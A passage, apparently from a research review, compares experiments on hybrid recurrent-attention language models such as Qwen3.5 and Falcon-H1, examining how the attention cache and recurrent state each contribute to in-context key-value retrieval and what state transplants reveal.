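| List element | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Language | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Persona | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B could usually name the language it had been told to use, but it gave the name in English. With only the state, it nearly always gave the name in the requested language.

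Some of these failures might occur because the models were never trained with half of their memory discarded. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one context with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, both models in the table took the value from the cache's context and the language from the state's. The separation is weaker in the larger Falcon-H1 models. At 34 billion parameters, both properties came from the expected source in only about 72% of cases, and the persona was preserved better in the cache (0.33) than in the state (0.18).

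The state keeps some information about individual words. When Qwen3.5-4B had only the state, it recognised 98% of the words from a list and wrongly accepted 10% of unrelated words. But it also accepted 87% of absent words that were closely associated with the list, such as "sleep" after "bed", "pillow" and "dream".

### Whether the two results conflict

Zeng and colleagues find that copying recurrent states changes which value a model retrieves, while Afendulev and colleagues find that retrieval follows the cache whatever the state. The results differ because the two groups intervened at different times. Zeng and colleagues exchanged the states after the model read the question, when the states contained the requested key. Afendulev and colleagues exchanged them before the question, so neither state could contain the key, and the recurrent layers then processed the question normally and could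 build a query from it.

The Encode–Address account predicts most of the split-prefill results. If the model keeps only the cache, it still has the dictionary's keys and values, and the question supplies the query, so lookup should mostly work. If it keeps only the state, it can still form a query, but the reader has no entries to compare it with. A recurrent state can thus determine which entry the model retrieves without holding the entry's value in a usable form.

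The two studies describe different roles, and they conflict only if "the recurrent state cannot retrieve" means that recurrent layers play no part in retrieval. Falcon-H1-3B lost about a third of its lookups when the old state was dropped, and neither study explains why. It is also unclear whether the findings of Zeng and colleagues apply to Falcon-H1, which runs attention and recurrence side by side within each layer, because they tested only models in which a recurrent block comes before the reader.

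The small effect that Kale and colleagues found after the last softmax layer is also compatible with zero accuracy, because doubling an answer's odds rarely makes it the model's first choice.

### What block-level experiments leave closed

The evidence for the Encode–Address circuit comes from two model families and from prompts with eight entries, built from a pool of 22 keys and 20 values. Exact transplants between two such prompts are possible because their words occupy matching positions. Ordinary questions rarely identify their target with a single token that matches a single entry. The two-hop questions are somewhat closer to ordinary questions, but they are also produced by a generator.

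State transplants also need care. In *Beyond K/V Caches*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) erased the convolution's recent inputs in Qwen3.5-9B. The damage outlasted the convolution window because the altered keys and values had entered the recurrent state. In a separate test, they brought a transferred state much closer to the target model's own, cutting the relative error from 1.01 to 0.28, but the model's predictions became slightly worse. The size of a change to the state therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect.

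None of these experiments explains how a recurrent block picks the requested key out of its state. Explaining that would require a query-key analysis of the block itself that accounts for decay and, in Qwen3.5, delta-rule writes. In the two Qwen models that Zeng and colleagues tested layer by layer, transplanting any one layer of the Address block alone didn't redirect any answers, so an analysis would have to follow three recurrent layers and the MLP layers between them. Granite 1B looks easier to analyze, because transplanting layer 23 alone redirected 93% of answers and only one other recurrent layer separates it from the reader.
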